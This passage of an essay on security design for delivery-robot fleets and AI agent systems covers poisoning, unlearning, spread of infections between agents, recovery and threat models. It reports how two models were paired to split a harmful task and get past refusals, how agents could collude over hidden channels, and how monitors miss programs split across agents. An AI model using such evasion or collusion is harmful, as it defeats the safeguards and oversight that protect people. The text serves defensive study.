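| Retrained only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversed the training steps on the poisoned examples | 10.0% (chance) |

Continued training on clean data, the simplest method, recovered most of the lost accuracy, while three of the other methods left the model worse than before. According to the paper's text, SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but that does not fit the figures in the paper's table. Continued training typically failed against attacks that do not reduce overall accuracy, such as one that makes the classifier mislabel a particular image. A company that judged its recovery by overall accuracy would therefore miss the attacks that are hardest to remove.

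Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise $\xi_z$, with standard deviation $\epsilon$, to some training images and later checked whether the model retained a trace of it:

$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g_z \rVert}$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the model's error on the original image, and the angle brackets multiply it by the noise pixel by pixel and add up the results. For noise the model never trained on, these scores average about 0. A higher average means the model still depends on the noise. A standard membership inference test suggested that most of the methods had worked on the image classifier, but these scores showed that none had completely removed the noise's influence.

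The researchers offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. Poisoned examples also move the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the updates from clean data, so training on clean data hardly reverses the change.

Later work gives little reason to overturn the result. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the company has already identified the poison, and reports that the success of unlearning varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack. *Position* (2026) accepts the finding and recommends poisoning as a test of unlearning, because poisoning reveals the influence that deleted data still has after a model stops reproducing it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that five unlearning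 methods needed between 6 and 70 per cent of the computing resources of full retraining on poisoned image data. SSD, which needed the least, was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues had tested.

Approximate methods may still be the only practical option for the developer of a very large model, especially if the developer has found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster modified SSD for that situation and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. The courier company has less reason to risk an approximate method, because it can repeat 19 nights of training in under two days.

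Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data that slow some unlearning methods, which is an attack on availability. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who plants data that do little harm until the company deletes some of them at the attacker's request. A company should therefore test its policy after every deletion, including those customers request.

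### Restoring a team together

If the company restores one robot and leaves the other four running, they may corrupt it again. Their false reports can put the wrong closures back on its map, and its new records can carry the error into the next night's training. A simple model from the study of epidemics shows how fast the company has to work. Let $r$ be the fraction of a large fleet that is compromised. Each compromised robot corrupts $b$ others a day when almost all the rest are clean, and the company repairs compromised robots at a rate of $\gamma$ a day:

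$$\frac{dr}{dt} = b\,r(1 - r) - \gamma r$$

When $r$ is small, the attack grows if $b$ is greater than $\gamma$ and shrinks if $b$ is smaller. With $b = 0.3$ and 10 compromised robots in a fleet of a hundred, the model gives:

| Repair rate per day | Compromised after 10 days | After 30 days | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 30 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a repair rate of 0.2, the attack grows until a third of the fleet is compromised at any time, even though the company repairs robots every day. The company can repair them faster or stop the robots from accepting each other's reports during the repair. If blocking the reports cuts the spread rate $b$ to 0.1, a repair rate of 0.2 is enough to end the attack.

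The model assumes that any robot can corrupt any other and that a repaired robot is as vulnerable as before. With only five robots, the company can avoid the race by stopping all five, clearing their maps and loading the same trusted checkpoint before any of them sends a report. This is harder if other organisations own some of the agents.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same equation for agents that run on models that process text and images. The agents talk in pairs, and each keeps an album of images. One agent in each pair picks an image that suits the conversation and sends it to the other, which stores it. An attacker can design an image that makes agents produce harmful text and that they pick very often, so it spreads from album to album.

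Wu and colleagues propose a "cure" image that agents choose over the harmful one. A few agents under the defender's control create the cure, which spreads in the same way as the attack. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones. The defender doesn't need access to every agent, which helps when the agents have different owners.

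In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object that the cure suppresses the attack without restoring the agents, because the agents keep picking the cure and their conversations become alike. In their method, each agent simulates future conversations as several different characters. If all the characters pick similar images and say similar things, the agent is probably infected.

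The repair then depends on the age of the infection. If its behaviour has just changed sharply, the agent returns to a recent version of its album. If the change is older, the agent repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each half until it finds the harmful image. This reduced the highest cumulative infection rate in the experiments from over 95 per cent to below 5.47 per cent. The method looks for agents that have become repetitive, so it would probably miss an image that acted only on a rare trigger.

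### Copies, credentials and tests

Recovering an album is easy because the harmful image stays recognisable, but a false report may survive as a closure on a shared map, a line in a daily summary, a changed delivery estimate and a slightly different policy. Yang and colleagues conclude in their review that "containment is not recovery". Besides containing the attack, a team has to trace everything that came from it, revoke any authority passed on during it, repair the stored information and verify that the system is secure again. Revoking a permission may not be enough if an agent has already used it to obtain a password or start another agent.

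Yang and colleagues found that researchers had studied recovery much less than the spread of attacks, and had evaluated it less directly than prevention and containment. The records needed for tracing are also rare. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 20 examined full traces of what the agents did, but only one explicitly recorded which events depended on which. The courier company could make tracing easier by storing each map entry and summary with the identifiers of the reports it came from.

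Before the robots return to service, the company should repeat the attack on a test copy of the repaired system and check that training now rejects the false records. It can also repeat the earlier comparison on recorded observations, this time between the restored policy and checkpoint 11. This comparison takes minutes but covers only situations in the recordings.

A trial on the street takes longer. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in the detour rate from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 203 trips, which is ten days for one robot or two days for all five. Sending out one robot first limits the harm if the repair has failed, but the company must wait longer to find out. If the company still suspects a hidden backdoor, it can use a method that removes backdoors without finding them, if one applies.

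### What can be restored

How much a company can recover depends on which protection goal the attack violated:

| Goal | What the company can restore | What it needs | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The delivery service | Working robots and a usable policy | Parcels that arrived too late |
| Integrity | A correct policy and correct data | A trusted earlier state, or logs clean enough to retrain from the beginning | The results of bad decisions already made |
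| Confidentiality | Control of access from now on | New keys, passwords and routes | The secrecy of what the attacker has read |

Availability is usually the quickest to restore, because an old policy can deliver parcels while the company investigates. Integrity is harder to restore. If the contractor planted a backdoor before the first checkpoint, the company has no clean state to return to and must train a new policy from data and code that it trusts.

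Restoring a checkpoint can't make leaked information secret again. The company can replace a stolen key in minutes, making the old one useless. It can change a leaked route plan by the next morning, and a stolen copy of the policy becomes less useful as the town and the real policy change. Customers can't easily change their addresses, so apart from planting false entries, the company can only warn them.

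Unlearning doesn't solve this problem either, because it changes the company's model and not the copy a thief has already taken. It may also leave traces in the company's own model. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that slightly altered inputs can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one even when all the training data were clean, which is a separate privacy risk.

Rolling back to restore integrity can also undo earlier work on confidentiality. If a customer asked the company on day 20 to delete her data, checkpoint 11 may still be influenced by that data, and the logs in the backup may still contain it. The company has to keep a list of deletion requests outside the backup and apply it again after every rollback. If her deliveries began before night 11, the company must also unlearn them from checkpoint 11 or go back to a checkpoint from before her first delivery.

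## Combining the goals in one security design

A rollback that restores the robots' policy can also bring back data that the company has promised to delete. If the company chooses its controls one at a time, it will discover such conflicts late, probably during an attack. It can find them earlier by considering together what it could lose, which attackers it expects, which controls are possible and what each control assumes.

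### Ranking the harms

The earlier formula for expected loss left out harm that happens at once. If $F$ is that immediate harm, the total harm from a successful attack is

$$H = F + c\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{recover}})$$

With invented figures, the company's list might look like this:

| Event | Immediate harm | Cost per day | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor sends a robot into traffic | £500,000 | £2,000 | 5 | £510,000 |
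| A thief copies a year of customers' addresses | £80,000 | – | – | £80,000 |
| False records turn the robots away from Mill Street | – | £2,000 | 12 | £24,000 |
| A rival copies the policy | £15,000 | – | – | £15,000 |
| A jammer blocks the robots' reports | – | £2,000 | 1 | £2,000 |

Detecting and repairing attacks twice as fast would save £12,000 on the false records, but it would prevent only 1 per cent of the harm from the backdoor and none of the harm from the stolen addresses. The company should therefore spend its money for those two attacks on prevention. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend deciding which actions need a person's approval based on how reversible they are, so an employee has to approve any new policy that changes how the robots cross roads.

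### Choosing a threat model

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attacker can start:

| Position | In the robots' town | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the system | The rival's staff on the pavement | What the cameras see |
| Authorised user | A customer with an account | Addresses and delivery instructions |
| Member of the group | Someone who has tampered with a robot | That robot's reports and records |
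| Shared infrastructure | A contractor with an account at the depot | The training code, and perhaps the checks on it |

The threat model also has to specify how long the attacker has and what the company wants to protect. The company decides to defend its policy and its customers' addresses against a rival who controls one robot for up to a month, can stage events in the street and knows every security control. It also defends against a contractor who proposes malicious code.

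The design does not try to defend against an attacker who controls both the training server and the signing computer, or against two dishonest robots. The second exclusion matters because, without signatures, five robots can tolerate only one dishonest robot. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that security designers usually assume all compromised machines work together, so a second dishonest robot should count as an accomplice of the first.

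### Filling in the table

The company can now look for controls for each combination of protection goal and defensive goal:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Announce that the address files contain traceable false entries | Announce that the company traces false reports and sues | Weak, because few people who leave boxes on a pavement expect punishment |
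| Prevent | Encryption, least privilege, differential privacy | Signatures, limits on each robot's records, approval of code | Spare robots, a second radio channel |
| Deflect | Bait files | A fake report channel | No good control against a jammer |
| Detect | Alarms on the bait files, but no good control against watching from the pavement | Checks on reports and on each new policy | Counts of late parcels and waiting times |
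| Recover | New keys and routes, but no way to make addresses secret again | Checkpoints and clean logs | An older policy, human couriers |

The table also does not show a gap in the integrity controls. If the contractor trains the policy by a method the company cannot specify, no control in the table reliably prevents or detects a cryptographic backdoor. The company can avoid this problem by running the training itself.

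Where a cell has no good control, the company can often do more elsewhere in the same column. For example, it can delete addresses after 30 days. At 100 deliveries a day, that leaves about 3,000 to steal instead of 36,500. If the harm is proportional to the number stolen, it falls from £80,000 to about £6,600.

Tables of this kind date back to at least 1991, when John McCumber arranged information security as a cube. The cube has the three protection goals along one side, three states of information (stored, in transit and being processed) along the second, and three kinds of safeguard (technology, policy and people) along the third. *Extending the McCumber Cube to Model Network Defense* (Price, 2008) extends it to help designers choose countermeasures for a given security goal, since picking them ad hoc is not enough. Checking each state is useful for the robots because a signature protects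 a report in transit, but the report can still do damage when the training run processes it.

The company settles on these main controls:

| Control | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A separate signing key in each robot | The company revokes the key of a robot that someone has tampered with |
| Reports that expire after 20 minutes | Another robot can go and look |
| A score for each robot whose reports others contradict | The company knows how often others contradict honest reports |
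| No journey counts for less than 0 points in training, and each robot can log at most five journeys a day on any street | At most one robot is lying |
| A comparison of the old and new policies every morning | The recorded situations include the ones that the attacker cares about |
| Differentially private training | The company treats all of one customer's data as a single record |
| Checkpoints that the training server cannot alter | At least one is older than the attack |
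| Bait files and a fake report channel | Honest software has no reason to touch them |

### Following one false report

One night, the rival opens robot 3 at the charging station, installs its own software and puts the robot back. Robot 3 still delivers parcels, but whenever it drives down Mill Street, it reports that the street is blocked and logs a 30-minute journey.

Deterrence has failed, because the rival has attacked. Deflection fails too, because the rival controls a real robot and so has no use for a fake report channel. The false report has a valid signature, and it also passes the distance rule because the robot that sent it really is in Mill Street.

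The other four robots avoid Mill Street. The depot has no second report to compare with the first, so a trimmed mean does not help. After 20 minutes the report expires, and the next robot heading that way finds the street clear. The expiry limits the damage, but the clear street does not prove that robot 3 lied, because the blockage might have cleared in the meantime.

The depot therefore keeps a cumulative-sum score for each robot. If the next visitor contradicts 20 per cent of honest reports and 90 per cent of false ones, each contradiction adds $\ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$ to the score and each confirmation subtracts $\ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08$. Four contradictions in a row take the score past the alarm threshold of 5. If robot 3 lies twice a day, the chance of an alarm is about 66 per cent by the end of the second day and 91 per cent by the end of the third.

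Meanwhile, the false journeys enter the nightly training. In the earlier example, Mill Street averaged 6 points over 100 journeys and Church Lane 5, and five false journeys at −20 points were enough to turn the robots away. Now that no journey can count for less than 0, five false journeys lower the average only to

$$\frac{600 + 0}{105} \approx 5.71$$

The attacker needs 21 false journeys to push it below 5. At five a day, that takes five nights, even if no honest robot adds a journey in the meantime. The limits only delay the poisoning, but the alarm will probably come before it succeeds. The company then revokes robot 3's key, removes everything the robot logged since its last trusted inspection, and repeats two or three nights of training.

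A careful rival could log false journeys without making false reports. The score would stay at 0, and on the sixth morning the depot would have a policy that favors Church Lane. The comparison with the previous policy would reveal the change, and an employee would have to decide whether Mill Street had really become slower. If the employee wrongly released the policy, the company would have to notice the extra detours and late parcels, then return to a checkpoint.

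It is tempting to multiply the chances that each control fails. If the limits fail 20 per cent of the time, the score 10 per cent and the morning comparison 30 per cent, all three fail together only 0.6 per cent of the time, provided that the failures are independent. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker can switch off all three from the depot server. The combined failure rate is then

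$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.006 \approx 5.6\%$$

The shared server now accounts for about nine tenths of the risk. Moving one of the three checks to another computer would reduce it more than adding a fourth check to the shared server.

Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step of an attack does not protect a system if the attacker can cause the same harm another way. The rival could still crowd Mill Street with its staff, who need neither a key nor a robot. Signatures and contradicted reports are useless against them, so the company has to rely on the morning comparison and the council's camera.

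### Controls that work against each other

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish conflicts between security and usefulness from conflicts between two security requirements. Secure aggregation is an example of the latter. Suppose the company wants to keep the robots' logs off the depot server. Each robot could train on its own logs and send only the change it wants to make to a weight, $u_i$. To hide even that, every pair of robots shares a secret random number $s_{ij}$, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts:

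$$y_i = u_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji}, \qquad \sum_i y_i = \sum_i u_i$$

The depot receives five numbers that look random, but the secrets cancel when it adds them up, leaving the correct total.

Suppose four honest robots send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth, dishonest robot sends −6. If the depot had access to the individual values, a trimmed mean would give 0.97. With secure aggregation, it receives only the total, −2, and calculates an average of −0.4. It cannot distinguish this case from one in which all five robots sent −0.4.

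The company could require each robot to prove cryptographically that its value lies between −2 and 2, without revealing the value. The liar could then pull the average no lower than 0.4. Alternatively, the depot could add up the robots' values in smaller groups, which would narrow down the suspects but hide less. In a group of two, either robot could subtract its own value from the total and learn the other's.

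Monitoring also conflicts with confidentiality, because a central monitor concentrates both secrets and control in one place, as Yang and colleagues point out. Deleting addresses after 30 days reduces what a thief can steal, but deleting the whole trip record also leaves the company with less data for finding slow attacks. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 14,900 trips to detect a rise in the detour rate from 10 to 11 per cent with high probability. With 3,000 trips, the chance of detecting it is only about 57 per cent.

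The company can keep daily totals of trips and detours after it deletes the addresses, which is enough to detect a change in the overall detour rate. But if the extra detours all occur on deliveries to one address, the company can no longer find that pattern in the older data.

Deletion is harder still for checkpoints. If the company keeps nightly checkpoints for two months and monthly ones for three years, nearly a hundred saved policies may contain traces of one customer's data. The company can encrypt each customer's stored logs with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion, which makes every backup copy of the logs unreadable, but this doesn't remove the traces from the saved weights. Differential privacy limits what those weights reveal, so the company has a reason to use it even if it expects no attack.

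Digital identities can create a conflict too. The company needs keys to prevent forgeries, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain that dishonest agents can also use such keys to set up a hidden channel and confirm that they are talking to each other. This is a serious concern for agents that exchange free text. The robots' fixed reports leave less room for hidden messages, although two compromised robots could still signal by where they stop or how they move.

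Strict filters reduce service. The rule that no journey counts for less than 0 points also applies to genuine reports. If Mill Street became so slow that every journey scored −20, the rule would increase the number of journeys the robots need before they learn to avoid it from five to 21. The company has to choose between learning quickly from genuine bad scores and resisting false ones.

The conflict is not always this sharp. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe three defences for language-model agents that had very different effects on useful work:

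| Defence | Effect on security | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing every message between software-writing agents, to destroy hidden signals | Some hidden channels remained | Fully successful tasks fell from 15 of 50 to 3 or 4 |
| Giving agents false memories of refusing an attack and warning their colleagues | A simulated laboratory avoided an explosion in 90.0% of runs, up from 76.7% | Acceptance of unusual but harmless requests was 87.6%, compared with 87.1% |
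| Three filters around an agent that plans travel | Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2% | No loss reported |

Paraphrasing clearly sacrificed too much performance for the protection it gave. The false memories don't appear to have reduced performance, but the percentages would fit 23 and 27 successes in 30 runs, and with samples that small the improvement could be luck. The travel filters probably did well because they were built for a single task. A filter designed for hotel bookings can withhold everything a booking doesn't require, which is much harder when agents may have to discuss anything.

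### Whether three protection goals are enough

When the company discovers that robot 3 spent a night in the rival's possession, it has already lost something, even though it does not yet know whether anybody read or changed anything. Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, argues that the triad leaves out many kinds of loss that information security ought to prevent. He cites a 1991 paper that calls the usual definition "dangerously oversimplified".

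Parker later proposed six elements, adding possession (or control), authenticity and utility to the original three. Parker, in *Toward a New Framework for Information Security*, gives a separate scenario of loss for each. For the robots, the three additions might look like this:

- Possession: the rival takes a robot whose logs are encrypted. It may never read them, but the company no longer controls them.
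- Authenticity: a report arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, but the sender is a fake robot.
- Utility: the company encrypts its checkpoints and loses the key. The files are secret, unaltered and easy to reach, but useless.

Defenders of the triad can fit most of Parker's additions into their three goals. They can count an honest sender as part of integrity and useful work as part of availability, and treat a loss of possession as a higher risk of losing confidentiality or integrity. The additions are still useful in practice because they lead to different actions. A company that thinks about possession will revoke robot 3's key without waiting for evidence that somebody has used it, and one that thinks about utility will practise restoring a checkpoint before it needs to.

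Accountability, the ability to prove afterwards who did what, is harder to combine with the other goals. Suppose two robots protect their messages with a message authentication code, which requires both to have the same secret key. Each can be sure that the other's messages are genuine but can't prove it to the company, because either robot could have produced the code. The code therefore provides integrity but not accountability. Digital signatures provide both, as long as each robot has its own key.

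Harmful use of an intact system is the most difficult case. If a customer books the robots to deliver stolen phones, nobody has read secret data, altered a record or interrupted the service. For generative AI, NIST's 2025 taxonomy adds a class of attack called misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's limits on the system's use. Defenders of the triad can reply that such attacks violate the integrity of behaviour, because the system no longer acts as its owner intends.

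That reply is reasonable, but it makes "integrity" less precise. A robot that turns left because somebody poisoned its training and a robot that turns left because it was badly trained both fail to act as intended, yet only one has been attacked. Yang and colleagues therefore require a claim about the integrity of an agent's goals to name the objective it protects and the point at which a deviation becomes unauthorised. The company could write a list $B$ of forbidden outcomes and require that

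$$\Pr[\tau \in B] \le \eta$$

where $\tau$ is everything the robots do in a day and $\eta$ is a small number. "No parcel from an unidentified sender" could go on the list. The company can test such a rule, but it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to write down.

For the robots, it seems sensible to keep the triad for organising the table and add two rows to the list of requirements, one for accountability, which calls for separate keys, and one for misuse, which calls for checks on senders. The company might miss either one if it asked only about secrecy, alteration and interruption.

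### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim that security is non-compositional, meaning that a group of agents can fail a requirement even if every agent in it meets that requirement. Suppose the company's assistant for customer accounts can read customers' addresses but cannot send anything outside the company. A second assistant can email anyone but cannot read the addresses. Neither can leak the addresses alone, but they can leak them together if the first assistant passes them to the second.

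*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point. Let $C(S)$ be everything that an agent or group with capabilities $S$ can achieve. Here $a$ is reading addresses, $b$ is sending email and $x$ is leaking the list:

$$x \notin C(\{a\}), \qquad x \notin C(\{b\}), \qquad x \in C(\{a, b\})$$

The smallest example needs exactly these three capabilities, with the third depending on both of the others. A diagram that only links one capability to another cannot represent this, because neither $a$ nor $b$ alone leads to $x$. The paper acknowledges that its example is deliberately minimal. The theorem means that testing the members separately cannot guarantee that the group is safe, not that most groups are unsafe.

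In a case described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had removed. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to Claude and the plainly harmful parts to Llama. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code they wanted less than 3 per cent of the time, but together the models succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. In principle, the method still works whenever an attacker can pair a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that accepts them.

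*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a dangerous program whose parts run on different agents. A monitor attached to one agent can read only one part. A monitor with access to every agent's context could read the whole program, but it would still have to detect that the program is dangerous. The agents may also belong to different organisations, which are unlikely to give one monitor that access.

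The courier company owns all its agents, so it can do better. In the capability model, adding an agent never removes a capability. If the whole group cannot leak the list, no smaller group can, so the company only has to check the largest group whose members can communicate. That group will often fail the check, because its members together need wide permissions to run the business. The company can then cut connections between agents until no connected group has a dangerous combination of capabilities. For example, it could let the accounts assistant send the email assistant only delivery times, in a fixed format.

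It can also limit what the group can do, whatever the agents decide. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend such limits on permissions, resources and shared state because they limit the harm from attacks that nobody detects. In an earlier example, a forged report gave the five robots a 59 per cent chance of jamming Mill Street together. If robots need a pass to enter the street and the depot issues only two at a time, all five can never be there at once. But a failure of the pass system could stop deliveries, so the company has reduced some risk to safety by accepting some risk to availability.

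A group of agents can be more secure than a single agent because, for example, two robots can catch each other's mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that the same structure may raise or lower the risk depending on the models, the rules and what the system has to protect.

### Other ways to divide up defence

The five defensive goals are not the only way to organise such a design. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, groups security work into six functions:

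| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Nearest defensive goal | For the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | None | Decide who may stop the fleet and who answers for the contractor |
| Identify | None | List the assets and rank the harms |
| Protect | Prevent | Signatures, permissions, limits on records |
| Detect | Detect | Contradicted reports, comparison of policies |
| Respond | Partly recover | Revoke the key, pause training, tell customers |
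| Recover | Recover | Restore a checkpoint and return to service |

A designer who used only the five defensive goals could forget to decide who acts on an alarm. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's detection worked, but its staff let the test continue. That decision belongs under "respond" and "govern".

However, the NIST framework has no separate function for deterrence or deflection. A designer can put a decoy under "protect" or "detect", but none of the six functions prompts them to consider what an attacker wants or what else the attacker might attack.

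Yang and colleagues' description of a defence also has five parts, but it applies to one control at a time. For the score that identifies a lying robot, the answers might be:

| Part | The score for contradicted reports |
|---|---|
| Path target: which attack it interrupts | False reports from one robot, on the way to the other robots and the training run |
| Observation: what the defender can see | Signed reports and what the next visitor finds |
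| Intervention: what the defender can change, and when | The company can revoke the key, usually after two or three days |
| Trust boundary: what has to remain trustworthy | The depot server, the clocks and the other four robots |
| Recovery: what remains to be repaired | Records that have already entered the training |

This shows a weakness that neither of the other lists does. The integrity column has an entry for "detect", but the alarm arrives after two or three nights of training, and anyone who controls the depot server can switch it off. The description is less helpful for choosing between kinds of defence, and it has no obvious place for an attacker who decides not to attack.

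A company also cannot assume that an established framework covers the risks of a group of agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* rated 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. The best, from the security organisation OWASP, scored 65.3 per cent, and five threats appeared in none of the 16. Average scores were lowest for threats from unpredictable behaviour (1.23 on a three-point scale) and data leakage (1.34).

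These figures are rough. A generative AI system produced about 1,700 candidate threats, and one expert did the initial check. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the scores suggest, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33 per cent, so 65.3 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The list is also about agents that use tools and share memory, and many of its threats would not apply to five robots that exchange a street name and a time.
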